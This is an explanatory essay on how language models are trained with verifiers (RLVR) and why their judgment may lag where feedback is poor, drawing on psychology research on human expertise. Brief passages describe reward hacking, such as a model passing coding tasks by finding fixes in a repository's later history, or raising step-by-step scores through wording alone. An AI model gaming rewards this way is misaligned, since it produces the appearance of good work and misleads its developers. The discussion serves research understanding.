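# What training with verifiers implies for AI judgment where feedback is poor

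## Training with verifiers and the argument from human expertise

AI developers now teach language models much of their skill in mathematics and programming by setting them problems that a computer program can mark right or wrong. Many questions people want to ask AI can't be marked this way, such as whether a policy will do what its backers expect or whether an AI system is safe to release. Psychologists who study human experts have found that practice makes people reliable only under certain conditions, including good feedback, and AI may have a similar limit. This matters for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, because a leading plan for keeping very capable AI safe is to have AI systems do more and more of that research.

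### How developers make a language model

A large language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

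The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents this in unusual detail, because the team published its data and code along with its six models. The largest has about 375 billion parameters and was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, some of it written by other models, and then on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. Pretraining takes most of the computing power and gives the model most of its knowledge.

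The pretrained model is good at continuing text but much less good at carrying out a task. Post-training fixes that through imitation and reinforcement learning. In imitation, the model trains on worked demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, something scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The K2 Team trained five copies of its largest model this way, each in one area, such as search or scientific reasoning, and then merged them into one. Commercial developers publish less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the same order, pretraining and then post-training, without the amounts.

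A verifier is a program or procedure that marks an answer right or wrong, such as an answer key, a proof checker or a unit test (a small program that checks whether another program behaves as it should). Verifier-driven training, technically called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), uses a verifier to provide the reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls it "the post-training method of choice" for bringing out reasoning ability.

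### One step of verifier-driven training

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a problem from a 2025 school competition in its experiments. The task is to count the pairs of whole numbers *x* and *y*, both between −100 and 100, that satisfy 12*x*² − *xy* − 6*y*² = 0. The equation describes two straight lines, one passing through 51 such pairs and the other through 67. Both lines pass through (0, 0), so the answer is 51 + 67 − 1 = 117.

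A training step starts with a batch of problems like this one. In the run that DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, each step used 32 problems, and the model wrote 16 separate answers to each, 512 in all. The answers differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. The verifier then marks every answer. In the notation of Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, with *x* now standing for the question, *y* for the model's response and *a*(*x*) for the reference answer, the reward is

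*r*(*x*, *y*) = 1 if the final answer in *y* matches *a*(*x*), and 0 otherwise.

Only the end result counts. A response that does everything properly but counts (0, 0) twice and reports 118 gets 0. A muddle that happens to finish on 117 gets 1. (For programming problems, DeepSeek ran the model's code against a set of test cases. It also gave a separate reward for laying out the response in the required format.)

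Next, the procedure compares each answer with the others to the same problem by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it scores +3.87. The procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in right answers more probable and those in wrong answers less probable, in proportion to these scores, so a right answer has more effect when right answers are rare. A cap limits the effect of any one update, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

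DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps without ever showing the model a worked solution. The model's score on a 2024 competition in the same series rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

If all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Clay and colleagues studied this in a toy setting that rewarded only the production of a particular film quotation. A model that already produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it, while a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. Giving partial credit for near misses can solve this problem, but only if someone can define what counts as a near miss.

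Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gathered accounts from 18 people at AI labs and companies that build training tasks. Several wanted a model to succeed at a new task at least 2–3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. The tasks now extend well beyond competition mathematics. In one kind, the model has to repair a code repository that fails a test. In another, it has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates on an imitation holiday-rental website. A program can check the result in both cases.

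Where no reference answer exists, developers have often used a reward model, which is a second model trained on people's preferences between answers to score whole responses. Yin and colleagues point out that it is never given a reference answer. Its score predicts what people would like, and people can like an answer that is wrong. DeepSeek used reward models for general requests, though it trained one of them on 66,000 pairs of answers that had been compared by an earlier DeepSeek model instead of a person. The company added preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing better work. Reward hacking can also happen with verifiers. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described how a model might pass a coding task by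 looking up the fix in the repository's later history. Some newer methods fall between verifiers and reward models, in that an AI judge marks answers against a written list of criteria.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the best-known open problem in mathematics. It concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, and those points govern how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers.

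The proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), posted the next day. They had checked that the library stated the hypothesis correctly, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent proof checkers accepted the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that separate checks of all 175,187 files found no errors. A rewritten version of about 76,000 lines also passed.

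Alpöge had steered the work towards the approach that succeeded. But the proof draws on areas of mathematics that Alpöge had not mastered, and Claude did much of the technical work in them. Ordinarily, it would be unwise to announce a proof under those conditions. The checkers made it reasonable, because trusting the result no longer depended on any person having followed the whole argument.

Few people expected this so soon. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that superforecasters, or forecasters with strong records, had given a 10% chance that another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

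The proof alone cannot show how much of Claude's ability came from verifier-driven training and how much from pretraining, and people disagree about what it means for future AI. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Williams raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so models could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

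### Judgment, feedback and kinds of task

Mathematicians also want to know whether the proof contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere. Williams reports that its length and rough state have so far made this impossible to say. A proof checker won't settle the question, so somebody will have to read the proof and form a view. That takes judgment, which here means choosing or assessing well where no available procedure settles the answer.

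*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are crisp tasks. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about what counts as a good answer. Deciding what a research paper's findings imply is a fuzzy task.

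A crisp task can still be hard, as the Riemann hypothesis shows. Recognising whether a photograph contains a bus is a fuzzy task, because it is difficult to write down a rule for what makes an arrangement of coloured dots a bus. Yet almost anyone can look at the picture and say whether an answer is right, so a developer can collect thousands of these judgments and train on them. Trouble arises with hard-to-supervise tasks, which are fuzzy tasks where human judgment of the result is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light needed in order to travel. A student who learned from teachers' grades on essays about the nature of light in 1880 would have learned the teachers' error.

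Real work tends to mix crisp questions with matters of judgment. Whether a program passes its unit tests is a crisp question, but one researcher told Barber and Denain that many different solutions may pass, and some are better designed than others. Training that rewards only passing the tests gives all of these solutions the same reward.

Feedback varies with the task. Clean feedback is prompt, accurate, frequent and about the thing one wants to get right. A verifier for competition problems provides such feedback thousands of times a day. An official who helps design a pension reform may wait twenty years for the result, see it only once, and be unable to separate the reform's effects from those of other events in that time.

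Judgments usually come with some degree of confidence, which can also be checked. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. A common measure of forecasts is the Brier score, the squared error (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

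If the Riemann proof counts as a solution, the superforecasters' 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, which is very bad. If the year had ended without a solution, it would have scored (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. A single bad score does not show bad calibration, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Judging calibration requires a run of forecasts with outcomes that somebody can eventually record, and ethical questions may never have such outcomes.

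### The argument

With these terms in hand, the case for expecting weak AI judgment where feedback is poor has six premises.

1. **People become reliable judges only where the environment is regular and feedback is good.** The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out conditions of this kind in 2009. Where they fail, years of experience may leave a person no more accurate than before.

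2. **The same conditions govern what reinforcement learning teaches a model.** Training strengthens whatever earned reward. If the reward is missing, or follows something other than the quality of the answer, the model has no way to learn from it what a good answer is.

3. **Verifiers meet these conditions in mathematics and code, but not in policy, ethics or much of alignment research.** Policy results come late and tangled together, and no agreed answer key exists for ethics. In alignment research, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, nobody can safely release a possibly dangerous system just to see whether it misbehaves. Researchers study substitutes such as honesty tests, and then have to judge what those imply about the real thing.

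4. **Skill gained under a verifier carries over only weakly.** The technical word is transfer: improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. The premise allows for some transfer, from mathematics to programming for instance, and denies that enough of it reaches tasks that call for judgment.

5. **Nothing else in training makes up the lack.** The candidates include pretraining, which exposes the model to a vast amount of recorded human judgment, and the various rewards that developers use when they have no verifier.

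6. **Confidence and polish do not fall along with accuracy.** A model writes as fluently about a pension reform as about a theorem. If its answers get worse and its manner stays the same, a reader who cannot check the answer has little to go on.

The conclusion is that AI judgment in these domains will lag, and that the lag will be hard to see.

The argument uses the research on people only in premise 1, and that research bears on AI only if premise 2 is true. Someone who thinks models learn quite differently from people can set the research aside, but then has to argue about premises 3, 4 and 5 directly. Premise 5 is the broadest of the six because it covers every source of skill other than verifiers, and one good counterexample would refute it. Without premise 6, the argument would still predict weak judgment, but users could see the weakness and allow for it.

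"Lag" here means lag behind the same models' abilities in mathematics and code, not behind people. Officials, ethicists and alignment researchers work with the same poor feedback, and by premise 1 their judgment suffers for it. The conclusion could therefore be true of a model that gives better policy advice than most of the people it advises.

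## When practice makes people reliable experts

The best-known statement of Premise 1 comes from *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had expected to disagree. Kahneman was known for experiments in which people's intuitive judgments went wrong, while Klein studied professionals whose intuitions were often right. (An intuition here is a judgment that comes to mind before the person has worked anything out.) After several years of discussion, they agreed on when a professional's intuition deserves trust.

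### Firefighters, nurses and clinicians

Klein belonged to a tradition called naturalistic decision making, which studies experienced people at work. One of its early studies looked at the commanders of firefighting companies, who have to decide quickly and with little information. Most commanders thought of only one option, though Klein's team had expected them to compare two. They recognised the kind of fire, thought of an action that suited it, and imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work. If they found a flaw, they adjusted the plan, and they turned to another only if they could not easily fix the first.

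In another study, nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they did it. Researchers took them through particular cases in detail and drew out a list of signs. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which then became the basis of a training programme.

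Kahneman's tradition, heuristics and biases, began with much less flattering evidence about experts. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The outcomes ranged from success at college to violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, yet they were more accurate in almost every case. In 2000, a review of 136 such comparisons found that the formula did better in 63, the clinician did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65.

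Inconsistency explains some of experts' errors. In a study published in 1970, 29 clinicians used personality-test profiles to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg then built a formula for each clinician that imitated how that clinician weighed the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It contained only the clinician's own habits of judgment, so its advantage must have come from applying them the same way every time.

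As a young psychologist, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After watching the field tests and interviewing a candidate, he felt strongly that he knew how that person would do in training and in combat. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet his sense of knowing each candidate remained just as strong. He named this unjustified confidence the illusion of validity.

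### The two conditions

Kahneman and Klein explain both sets of findings with an idea from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who held that intuition is recognition. A cue in the situation calls up something from memory, and the memory supplies the answer. For this to work, the environment has to be high in what Kahneman and Klein call validity, meaning that there are stable relationships between identifiable cues and later events, or between cues and the results of possible actions. The person also has to have had a proper chance to learn the cues, which takes long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

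A burning building usually gives some sign that it is about to collapse, and a commander who has seen many fires can learn the signs. A share trader with twenty years' experience has had almost nothing to learn from, because if public information showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price. Kahneman and Klein, citing Philip Tetlock's research, put long-term political forecasting in the same class. Even where reliable signs exist, people may not get the practice they need to learn them. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters facing a skyscraper fire with unexpected damage to the heat shielding around the building's supports.

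High validity does not mean certainty. Suppose a poker player will win the hand only if the next card is one of 9 among the 46 that the player has not seen. The chance is 9/46, or about 20%. If the player can pay 20 chips for a chance at a pot of 120, the average gain from paying is

(9/46 × 120) − (37/46 × 20) ≈ 23.5 − 16.1 = 7.4 chips.

A poker player can be right to make a bet that will lose four times out of five. The odds are the same every night, so someone who plays thousands of hands can learn which bets are profitable, even though no single hand shows whether a bet was good. Kahneman and Klein therefore count poker as a high-validity environment.

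Kahneman and Klein argue that Meehl's clinicians judged poorly because the cues in most of the studies were weak, not simply because the clinicians were bad at thinking. When cues are clear, people usually find them if they get enough practice and quick, accurate feedback. When cues are weak, a formula has the advantage because it can detect faint regularities and apply them consistently, though it is still often wrong. Building a formula also requires feedback, in the form of a measurable outcome and similar past cases.

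Weather forecasting meets both conditions. Larrick and Feiler (2015) report in *Expertise in Decision Making* that when meteorologists gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. In many other kinds of judgment, people who are 90% confident are right only about 70% of the time. Forecasters make predictions every day from cues such as air pressure and wind, and they learn within 24 hours whether it rained. Experienced bridge players are almost as well calibrated, and they also get clear results soon after each judgment.

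### Skill with invisible edges

In most professions, people are skilled at some parts of the job and unskilled at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise. An auditor may be very good with "hard" data, such as the money customers owe, but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail.

In finance, valuing a company's shares and predicting whether their price will rise can look like almost identical tasks. Larrick and Feiler point out that an analyst can learn to estimate what the shares are worth, because earnings and a few other figures support a good estimate. Predicting whether the price will rise is harder, because everyone else in the market has made similar estimates and the price already reflects them. The same analyst can therefore be an expert at valuing shares but no better than chance at predicting whether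 their price will rise.

Professionals may not notice when they move from one task to another. Kahneman and Klein argue that people cannot tell by feel whether an intuition came from skill or from a rough mental shortcut. Confidence depends largely on how consistent the available information is, so several pieces of weak evidence that repeat each other can make someone very sure. Success at the short-term part of a job adds to the problem, because evidence of failure at the long-term part is late, rare and easy to explain away.

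Klein was more hopeful than Kahneman that experts can recognize the limits of their skill. Engineers and weather forecasters often refuse to give opinions outside their own area, and some physicians are good at noticing when a case fits no familiar pattern. Kahneman and Klein suggest that such caution is common in professions with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. If so, people are most likely to know their limits in the fields where they are most skilled.

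### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called learning environments kind if they give accurate and plentiful feedback, and wicked if the feedback is poor, misleading or missing. *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) made the distinction more exact by separating the setting where a person learns from the target setting where the person applies the lesson. An environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches. The paper's running example is a manager who learns from past employees how well a test score predicts performance, and then uses the test to choose among applicants.

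| How the two settings compare | What happens in the hiring example | Type |
|---|---|---|
| They match exactly | The test predicts performance perfectly | Kind |
| They match apart from random error | The test predicts performance imperfectly | Kind |
| The learning setting lacks part of the target setting | Nobody hires low scorers, so nobody sees how they would have done | Wicked |
| The target setting has shrunk to part of the learning setting | The best candidates have stopped applying, and the manager does not know | Wicked |
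| They overlap only in part, for a systematic reason | New employees get special mentoring, which improves their performance | Wicked |
| They have nothing in common | The manager goes by physical appearance, which has no bearing on the work | Wicked |

An environment can be difficult without being wicked. If the test is very noisy, the manager will make many mistakes, perhaps more than in some of the wicked cases, but the errors are random and tend to cancel out as the manager sees more people. In a wicked environment the mismatch is systematic, so seeing more people doesn't remove it and may only make the manager more confident in the wrong lesson.

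A wicked environment is different from an ill-structured task, which lacks a clear goal or method. Recognising a bus in a photograph is ill-structured, but a child learns it in a kind environment because other people promptly and correctly say what the thing is. A manager who hires people can have a clear measure of success, such as sales in the first year, and still learn the wrong lesson.

The hardest case for any simple checklist is a physician at a New York hospital early in the twentieth century who had a reputation for spotting typhoid before other doctors could. The physician believed that the disease showed in the tongue, and went from patient to patient feeling tongues and predicting typhoid. The predictions kept coming true because the physician's hands were spreading typhoid from one patient to the next.

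This feedback was excellent by several ordinary standards. It was frequent, it came soon enough to connect with the prediction, and it was accurate, since the patients really did have typhoid. The physician's record would have shown superb calibration, but not how the patients would have fared without the examination, which was spreading the disease. The physician wanted to know whether a patient already had typhoid and was learning only whether the patient had it after being examined. More practice would have made the physician more confident and infected more patients. So a long run of correct predictions is good evidence of skill only if the judge's own actions did not help cause the results.

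### The employer who sees only the people hired

Hillel Einhorn and Hogarth worked out much of the theory behind such cases decades earlier. In *Confidence in Judgment* (1978), they asked why people remain so confident in judgment that research shows to be poor. Part of their answer is that people usually act on their judgments, and the action determines which outcomes they see.

Take an employer with no skill at all, who has 100 applicants for 30 jobs. Suppose that 70 of the applicants would succeed if hired. The employer's choices are no better than a lottery, so on average they turn out like this:

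| | Would succeed | Would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Rejected | 49 | 21 | 70 |
| All applicants | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The employer sees only the top row, where 21 of the 30 people hired, or 70%, do well. The 70 rejected applicants would also have succeeded 70% of the time, so the success of the hires doesn't show that the employer judges people well. The employer can easily believe it does, because the 49 good applicants who were rejected went to work somewhere else. Across all 100 decisions, the employer was right only 42 times, by hiring 21 people who succeeded and turning away 21 who would have failed.

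The success rate depends heavily on things other than judgment. If 90 of the applicants would have succeeded, the same unskilled employer would have 27 successes out of 30 hires. How new employees are treated also matters. Suppose that, in the original example, mentoring rescues 5 of the 9 hires who would have failed. The employer now has 26 successes, or 87%. A more skilled rival who picks 24 good people out of 30 but gives them no mentors has only 80%, so comparing the two records would make the less skilled employer look like the better judge.

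The employer could test the selection process by hiring some of the applicants who looked worst and seeing how they did. If they succeeded as often as the favourites over several years, the employer would have to conclude that the selection process didn't work. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, describe a waiter who faces the same choice. The waiter gives better service to customers who look likely to tip well, and the better service may be why they tip more. To find out, the waiter would have to serve some promising customers badly and some unpromising ones well. Many people in this position would choose not to, because they might lose money.

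Missing outcomes do not always do harm. In the experiments in *Constructivist Coding*, people who learned a simple decision task from selective feedback performed no worse for it. They used their general knowledge of the task to fill in the outcomes they did not see. How well this works must depend on what people assume about those outcomes. *Why don't they learn?*, a commentary on managers' faith in their own hiring decisions, suggests that managers probably assume the people they rejected would have done badly. If so, every rejection makes their record look more successful to them.

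### Comparisons across professions

If premise 1 is right, skill should vary between professions with the regularity of the work and the quality of the feedback. *Competence in Experts* (Shanteau, 1992) offers evidence that it does. Shanteau noticed that researchers who thought poorly of experts had mostly studied people who predict human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who admired experts had concentrated on fields such as physics, where the objects of study stay the same.

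Shanteau found good performance among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they did well at some tasks and badly at others. Predictable outcomes and good feedback were among the features that distinguished the stronger fields.

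This is suggestive, but professions differ in many ways at once, and a whole profession is a crude unit of comparison. *Expertise of Court Judges* (Shanteau and Dalgleish, 2010) argues for assessing experts on the specific tasks they perform. Weather research supports this approach. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) reports that accuracy varied much more between tasks than between forecasters, and that a task's predictability was an excellent guide to accuracy.

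Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, tested the role of predictability with much more data. Deliberate practice is structured activity designed to improve performance, such as working on a difficult passage of music. The psychologist Anders Ericsson and colleagues had argued in 1993 that differences in the amount of such practice largely explain why only some people become experts. Macnamara and colleagues combined 88 studies with 11,135 participants and calculated how closely hours of practice correlated with performance. They reported the share of variance in performance that practice explained, which is the square of the correlation. If that share were 100%, a person's performance could be predicted exactly from their hours of practice.

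For highly predictable activities such as running, the correlation between practice and performance was 0.49, so practice explained about 24% of the differences in performance between people. The share was 12% for moderately predictable activities such as fencing and 4% for unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in an aircraft. By field, practice explained 26% of the differences in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and under 1% in the professions. These figures are as first published. After a correction by Macnamara and colleagues (2018), the overall share usually quoted is 14% instead of the original 12%.

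The pattern fits premise 1, since practice correlated most strongly with performance in the most regular activities. But the result for professions rests on only seven estimates from 321 people, which is too little to show that practice is useless there. The analysis also measures whether people who practise more perform better, not whether practice is necessary. If every surgeon in a study had practised for 10,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences in their performance, even if nobody could operate without it.

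Another weak point is how studies measure practice. Practice explained 20% of the variance in performance in studies that asked people in interviews to recall their hours, but only 5% in studies that kept a running log. Measurement error can hide a real connection, but Macnamara, Moreau and Hambrick (2016) say in *The Relationship Between Deliberate Practice and Performance in Sports* that practice left most of the variance unexplained under a wide range of assumptions about this error.

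Supporters of Ericsson's view object that the meta-analysis counted too many activities as deliberate practice. They reserve the term for individual training with a clear goal and immediate, informative feedback, and they find a stronger connection between practice and performance when they apply these stricter criteria. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, question whether the view is a testable scientific theory. Premise 1 could hold either way, because it isn't about how much talent matters. If the connection is stronger under the stricter definition, that would support the premise, since the definition includes feedback.

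Even good feedback may not be enough. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2022) gave people in a laboratory repeated feedback on a problem that requires combining new evidence with how common something is in general. People tend to neglect how common it is, and many kept making this error despite feedback that could have corrected it. Premise 1 is only that reliable judgment requires good conditions, not that everyone who has them will learn.

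### Who counts as an expert

Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by asking their colleagues, which weakens some of the evidence that practice makes people reliable. A fire captain could count as an expert because other firefighters say that a fire would have spread less had the captain been there, even if the captain doesn't make the best possible use of the available cues. The unfavourable evidence largely avoids this weakness because Meehl compared clinicians with a formula. However, a clinician could be much better than a beginner and still do worse than the formula. Part of the contrast between the two professions may therefore come from the standards that researchers applied to them.

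Colleagues can also agree and be badly wrong. Larrick and Feiler point out that doctors accepted bloodletting for centuries, and that an astrologer can reason consistently and eloquently about the stars without predicting anything. They define expertise as superior performance that a person can reproduce. Kahneman and Klein accept peer judgment only if there is some evidence that the consensus reflects real success.

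The contrast remains when researchers use the tougher standard. The forecasters in the 1997 study did about as well as a statistical formula and better than the forecasting model then in use. The neonatal nurses' judgments could be confirmed or contradicted by a blood test. But premise 1 is very hard to test where no such check exists, because it predicts that judgment will be unreliable exactly where nobody can measure reliability. Ethics may be the extreme case.

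### Experts who work things out

Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and extending their work to every kind of judgment, as premise 1 does, is a large step because some experts do well by reasoning explicitly. Larrick and Feiler describe research in which experienced physicists approached a problem through the principle that governed it, such as the conservation of momentum, while beginners looked at surface features such as a slope. Kidney specialists faced with confusing symptoms drew more on basic science than medical students did. People who reason this way can sometimes handle a case unlike any they have had feedback on.

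Kahneman and Amos Tversky found something similar in an early study. They asked statistically sophisticated researchers, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many participants certain experiments would need. The researchers relied on intuition and chose poorly, even though they knew rules that would have prevented their mistakes. Years of training and experience had not fixed their intuitions, and Kahneman and Tversky advised researchers to calculate the sample size instead. Someone who does the calculation can give a reliable answer without ever having had good feedback on their guesses.

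So premise 1 is false if it means that each person must have learned from their own feedback. Larrick and Feiler explain that people can do without it because they inherit knowledge that others have tested. For example, a person can be told which mushrooms are poisonous. A medical student begins with the results of thousands of studies and only later sees patients. The student still needs practice in applying that knowledge, preferably with an experienced doctor there to correct mistakes.

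Inherited knowledge is reliable only to the extent that it has been tested. Before the 2008 financial crisis, much of the financial industry relied on a formula for how the risks of different investments move together. The formula did not account for how mortgage defaults could spread as house prices fell, so people could apply it correctly and still misjudge the risk.

Premise 1 therefore has to be weakened. Reliable judgment needs good feedback, either in the judge's own experience or in the history of the methods the judge uses, and those methods have to fit the case. The argument about AI then depends more on premise 5, because pretraining text mixes much that people have tested with much that they have not.

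## How a model in training differs from a person learning from feedback

Premise 2 takes conditions that psychologists worked out by studying people and applies them to models. Models learn differently from people in ways that could make those conditions more or less important.

A model gets far more practice than a person. DeepSeek's training run produced more than five million marked answers, whereas a fire commander who went to a fire every day for forty years would see fewer than 15,000 fires. A developer can also train one model on mathematics, code repair and web search together, while a person who spends ten years becoming a good auditor has no time to become a good surgeon as well.

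A model gets much less information from each attempt than a person does. It may write thousands of words before its final answer and then receive a single number as its reward. The training procedure applies that number to every token, including those in wrong turns, and relies on a large volume of answers to average out the mistakes. A nurse who misjudges a baby's condition can ask a colleague which sign mattered, and one explanation may be enough. Some developers train a second model to score each step, but this introduces its own errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, describes a model whose reward rose under such step-by-step scoring. When researchers rephrased the model's answers, 43% of the gain disappeared, which means much of it had come from wording.

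After release, a model mostly stops learning. Bowkis and colleagues treat each AI agent as having fixed abilities until its successor replaces it. If a model advises an official on a pension reform and the reform fails, the official may learn from it, but the model's parameters don't change. Developers could train models on real use, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks they probably will. For now, a later model could learn about the failure mainly from what people write about it.

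### Judgment inherited from text

No human novice starts with anything like pretraining. Anthropic says the training data for Claude Fable 5.1 includes public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text written by other models. Text on this scale includes a great deal of expert judgment, such as medical case reports, court rulings and reviews of failed policies.

Suppose a case report lists a patient's symptoms and then gives the doctor's diagnosis. A model trained to predict the diagnosis has to use the symptoms, so over many reports it can learn which symptoms go with which diagnosis without seeing a patient. If the doctors learned from good feedback, the model benefits from that feedback too. This seriously challenges premise 5, which holds that nothing else in training makes up for the lack of a verifier.

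Pretraining rewards the model for predicting what the author wrote, whether or not it was true. It rewards predicting a share tipster's column in the same way as predicting a meteorologist's forecast. Training on more text does not correct an error that most authors share, such as the nineteenth-century belief in the aether.

Text sometimes contains the correction too. A history of the 2008 financial crisis may describe both the formula that banks trusted and what was wrong with it. In other cases the outcome never came, or nobody wrote it down. The written record has the same gap as the employer's view of job applicants, because people write about the projects they carried out and can seldom report how the rejected ones would have gone. Pretraining should therefore give a model its best judgment in fields where somebody once had good feedback, and a mix of sound and unsound opinions elsewhere.

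A pretrained model can continue a text as an expert would or as a crank would, depending on how the text begins. Post-training has to make expert answers more likely, so the developer needs a way to tell which answers those are.

### What reinforcement learning draws out and what it adds

Reinforcement learning might teach a model something new, or it might only make the model use abilities it already has. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi discuss, researchers trained a small mathematical model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with random rewards. Its score on a standard set of 500 problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct.

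Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the gain must have come from something already in the model. Researchers disagree about what that was. One explanation is that the cap on updates favours habits the model already has, which here included reasoning in computer code. Another is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of a problem, it could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a model from another family. A third is that strong models in general can gain from random rewards.

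Random rewards did little for two other families of models, or made them worse. Most of the original gain also vanished on competition problems from 2025. On a benchmark free of leaked problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains, so good feedback did help. But when a model may have memorised the test, almost any reward can look useful.

Training can produce a new ability by making old ones more reliable. Suppose a proof takes five steps, and the model gets each step right 20% of the time. It will complete the proof in 0.2⁵ of its attempts, or about one in 3,000. If practice on easier problems raises its success at each step to 80%, that becomes 0.8⁵, or about one in three. Before the practice, the model sometimes got each step right but almost never completed the whole proof. No training text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so Claude must have done more than recall one.

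This kind of improvement depends on a reward that favours the better step. In another study, three models were rewarded during training for giving their own most common answer. Their average scores stayed level or rose, but they lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%. Without outside information, training mostly made their answers more consistent, which supports premise 2.

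### When the verifier is wrong

According to Premise 3, mathematics and code have good feedback, but verifiers in both fields make mistakes. Some reject correct answers. For example, a program that only compares text will mark 0.5 wrong if the answer key has 1/2. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never pass a wrong answer but reject 7–14% of right ones on average. On general science questions, they reject 42–65% of right answers.

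Tests for computer programs more often err by accepting wrong programs, because they cover only the cases someone thought to include. When researchers expanded the tests for a standard set of programming problems 80-fold, models' measured success fell by as much as 19–29%. In another study, an automated search found a wrong repair that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark based on real software faults. Even a proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes its formal statement, so someone still has to check that the statement means what people intended.

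To see how such errors affect training, let *a* be the share of wrong answers that the verifier passes and *b* the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer earns 1 − *b* on average and a wrong one earns *a*, so the advantage of being right is

1 − *a* − *b*.

With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, the advantage is 0.7 instead of 1. If the errors are random, theory predicts that learning slows as the advantage shrinks, stops at zero, and goes in the wrong direction below zero.

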